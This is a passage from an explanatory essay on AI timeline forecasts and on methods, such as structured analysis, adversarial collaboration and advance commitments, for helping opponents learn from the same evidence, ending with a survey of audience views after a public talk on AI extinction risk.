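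In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, require more openness from AI companies, and spread power among more companies and countries. Kapoor and Narayanan had supported more openness in the joint statement, which doesn't call for slowing research.

METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic then sharply changed the *AI 2027* team's forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the estimate is right, AI is speeding up research five months earlier than in their scenario. They all now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They use the term for the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI than employ the world's best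 human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest AI progress among them, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

This is a large change to base on one estimate with such a wide range, but the forecast can be tested early. It will have been wrong if AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027 and have not deliberately slowed down.

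Kapoor and Narayanan have said that if AI starts improving itself, as the forecast predicts, their whole thesis is more likely to be mistaken. But they don't expect better technical design to overcome the outside obstacles to building and using powerful AI. The next thing to watch would then be whether AI's abilities outside the laboratory also started to grow much faster. The two teams said in their joint statement that they were working together on ways to measure which future is approaching.

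## What helps opponents learn from the same evidence?

The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams are trying to agree in advance on what to measure, which is close to something Jervis recommended in 1968. Researchers and intelligence agencies have since tried several methods based on similar ideas. Few of these methods have been carefully tested, and the results are mixed.

### Jervis's safeguards

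Jervis thought officials would always have to interpret ambiguous evidence, but could reduce their mistakes through some habits. He thought they should state their assumptions and predictions as openly as possible, and decide before events happen what would count for and against their theories. They would then know when events had gone against their expectations, which would be a reason to reconsider.

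He admitted that this takes a lot of knowledge. He thought most scholars of international relations weren't sure what their own theories predicted. Forecasters have the same trouble with AI. In 2023, for example, the concerned camp was split on whether explosive economic growth would be a good or bad sign.

Jervis also wanted rival views to have an advocate. The attack on Pearl Harbor might have been less of a surprise if someone in Washington in 1941 had been assigned to argue that Japan would attack there. Before the Cuban missile crisis, several ships with especially large hatches sailed to Cuba riding high in the water, so their cargo had to be bulky but light. That pointed to missiles, but Jervis thought no one was likely to notice unless they were trying to prove that the Soviet Union would take great risks.

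He expected advocates to do better if they believed the view and had a stake in it. This conflicts a little with another of his safeguards, which was to keep people's careers and identities from depending on a particular view of other countries. An advocate with a stake may be good at finding evidence but bad at judging it. He pointed out that the CIA, for example, would lose its special place in government if people decided that espionage no longer mattered much.

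Jervis conceded that his safeguards would use resources, cause arguments and still leave some mistakes. He also chose his examples knowing how events had turned out. An advocate who warned of every possible surprise attack would have raised many false alarms.

### Does structured analysis help?

After the September 11 attacks and the mistakes about Iraq's weapons, a 2004 law required American intelligence agencies to use "structured analytic techniques". One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts. It works like this:

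1. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence.
2. She rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2.
3. She removes evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart. This should get rid of things like the tanker trucks in Iraq, which fitted both theories.
4. She adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.

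The last step can give strange results because it counts only the evidence against each hypothesis. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support hypothesis A (2 each) and one strongly contradicts it (−2). Hypothesis B has one weak point in its favor, one weak point against it (−1), and three ratings of zero. B wins because it has only −1 against it, compared with −2 for A. The technique also ignores how likely each hypothesis was to begin with.

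*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) points out that agencies adopted such techniques with little evidence that they work. In a later randomized test, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated the chance that a captured man belonged to each of four fictional tribes. They knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in it, such as using social media or speaking a certain language, so Bayes' rule gave a correct answer. Half the analysts used analysis of competing hypotheses, which they had just learned, while the others worked however they liked.

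| | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between the analysts' ratings of each clue's usefulness and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The technique made analysts much better at seeing which clues mattered, but their probabilities were no more accurate and, if anything, less so. With 25 people in each group, though, the differences in the first two rows could be due to chance.

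Correcting the arithmetic helped more. If someone's probabilities added up to 120%, such as 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the researchers subtracted five points from each. Corrections like this cut the average error by 35%. FRI could make similar checks while forecasters are still working, since some of its participants in 2023 also gave probabilities that couldn't all be true.

Other tests of the technique have been no more encouraging. In 2008, Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced confirmation bias (favoring evidence for what one already believes) in ordinary people but not in analysts. In 2019, Whitesmith found no reduction. The British analysts also hadn't spent years arguing about the four tribes, so their test can't show whether the technique would help people with strong opinions.

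*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested how well people with mainstream or skeptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change judged whether factual claims were true. They were more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better, after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after talking to one. However, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so it was easy to improve on. The claims also had known answers, which forecasts for 2100 don't.

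### Kahneman's proposal

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wanted opponents to work together instead of publishing critiques of each other. He had tried something like this decades earlier with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he recalled that most of their experiments succeeded but they never agreed on what the results meant.

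Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, set out rules for adversarial collaboration and tried the method on a puzzle about a woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

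Kahneman thought people make this mistake because they judge how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group. Ralph Hertwig thought the mistake should disappear if people estimated how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each description. When it didn't, he blamed the word "and", which can also mean "or". (Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is also inviting friends who aren't colleagues.) He predicted that the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" would remove the mistake, while Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't.

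Barbara Mellers acted as a neutral arbiter and collected the data. Different groups of students estimated the number of women in different categories, and these were the averages for Linda:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other categories each student saw | One | None | Five |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
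| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The first experiment's results favored Kahneman. Each student had also estimated an unrelated category, such as high school teachers. Hertwig then proposed removing that category, and the mistake disappeared when the questions used his wording. Kahneman proposed adding more categories, and the mistake returned.

Neither man had expected the extra categories to matter so much. They had also agreed that a third phrase, "bank tellers who are feminists", would remove the mistake, but in the first experiment it didn't. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause, and Kahneman conceded that people sometimes avoid the mistake. They had learned something that neither would have looked for alone, though they still disagreed about why people make the mistake.

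The researchers called the method new in the original article, but acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001) that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had done something similar in the 1980s. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a later replication by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, supported Kahneman on the Linda problem and found no sign that ambiguity caused the mistake. But the mistake didn't appear with a second character, James, according to *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

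### Do the opponents change their minds?

The psychologist Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock have since promoted adversarial collaboration through a program at the University of Pennsylvania. In a survey they conducted with Calvin Isch, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about a third of the 29 scholars surveyed reported that someone had changed their mind.

Even that figure may make the method look better than it is. No scholar surveyed said the results favored the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough. If a project's results favor one side, the other side should be able to say so. People whose theories did well may have been more likely to answer the survey, or respondents may have judged the results with the same bias the method is supposed to control. Isch and colleagues don't know of any such project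 in which one side openly admitted complete defeat.

Kahneman said in his lecture, "People don't change their minds." One scholar in the survey was a little more hopeful, writing that people "just open them a little wider".

The scholars were much more positive about the research itself. Most thought it was better than their other work, and nobody thought it was worse. Having to justify every choice to an opponent exposed decisions that would otherwise have looked natural. Of the 29 scholars, 27 said they would do it again, though nine of them only under particular conditions. But the survey covered only projects that were finished or nearly finished, and it relied on the scholars' own opinions of their work.

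Bowes and colleagues' study of political rigidity shows how opponents can make a test fairer. Before the main studies, about 2,000 people rated 52 political statements and 46 sources of information. The researchers then kept only those that all the rival theorists accepted as fair. A researcher working alone could easily have picked statements that made the other side look stubborn.

AI may make such projects easier to set up. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues took up a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a group of pictures. The two camps disagreed about whether the error is larger when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewer lives. Language models sorted out the competing claims, identified the central disagreements and suggested experiments. The researchers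 refined these into two experiments and found that the error was larger for such groups. The two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses then converged.

It isn't clear how much AI contributed to this success, because the project had no comparison with a collaboration that didn't use it. The project could also settle its dispute with a new experiment. The people forecasting AI risk in 2023 had no experiment that could settle their dispute about extinction by 2100, so software that organizes their arguments would probably help them less.

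### What does committing in advance prevent?

Under the 2001 rules, opponents should name results that would change their minds at least a little and say how they would interpret results they don't expect. The arbiter writes this down, which prevents opponents from misremembering what they predicted and makes it harder to claim that every possible result supports the same theory.

Committing in advance to how far an outcome should shift a forecast doesn't make anyone change their mind. Tetlock's political experts made such commitments, but according to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, surprised "hedgehogs" moved only 19% as far as they should have, and in some exercises they moved the wrong way. At 19%, an expert who should have dropped from 80% confidence to 50% would have stopped at about 74%.

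People can also think of new explanations once they see the results. The second Linda experiment was a "complete surprise" to Kahneman, who then suggested that students reason more carefully when they see only one category. His explanation was more than an excuse because it led to a new prediction, that the mistake should return if something distracts the students. The 2001 rules allow for such explanations by letting each side propose one more experiment. People forecasting a catastrophe usually can't run another experiment, so their new explanations are harder to judge.

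Opponents may also commit to a prediction without agreeing on what would count as a large effect. Bowes and colleagues chose not to set a threshold, because any threshold would have been arbitrary and earlier research offered no clear one, so their agreement on the numbers didn't settle which theory was right. Kahneman accepted this kind of outcome and suggested opponents could write up their results "in two voices".

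Even after making a clear commitment, forecasters can end up arguing about whether the event happened. They try to avoid this with the "clairvoyance test", which Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) mentions as a condition for scoring forecasts. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the words mean. "Will AI discover new science independently?" fails because it doesn't specify whether mathematical proofs count.

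Choosing a judge also helps. FRI chose a panel to judge its question about famous math problems. The panel's ruling gives the forecasters a final answer for scoring, even if some of them think it is wrong.

Careful wording can leave out events that matter. Before the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, for example, forecasters had not committed to what such a step would mean, so they could interpret it however they liked.

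### Who changed their mind at a public talk?

These methods are mostly for experts. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied how a general audience reacted to arguments about AI and extinction. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

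About 180 people attended, and 89 answered a survey both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range afterward, six chose a lower one, and 54 chose the same one. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The average is a better guide here because the median can only move from one wide range to another.

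People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing about it before.)

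The simplest explanation is that people who had already heard the arguments learned little from hearing them again. The 2023 skeptics, who had spent months on the subject the year before, also barely changed their estimates. Estimates before the event showed no clear relationship with familiarity, so a higher starting point doesn't explain why the more familiar members of the audience raised theirs less.

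This doesn't explain why some experts became less worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. But only two experts lowered their estimates, so there may be no pattern to explain. People also rated their own familiarity only after the event, so someone whose opinion had just changed might have decided they hadn't known much before.

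The audience's median estimate was already about 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, so the event can't show how committed skeptics would react. There was also no control group or later survey. Soares was studying the effect of his own talk, so some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted, although the survey was anonymous.

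The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher confidence and changed estimates as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. They probably did, but a persuasive talk can change people's beliefs whether or not it is right. A skeptic given the same hour might have moved the newcomers just as far in the other direction.
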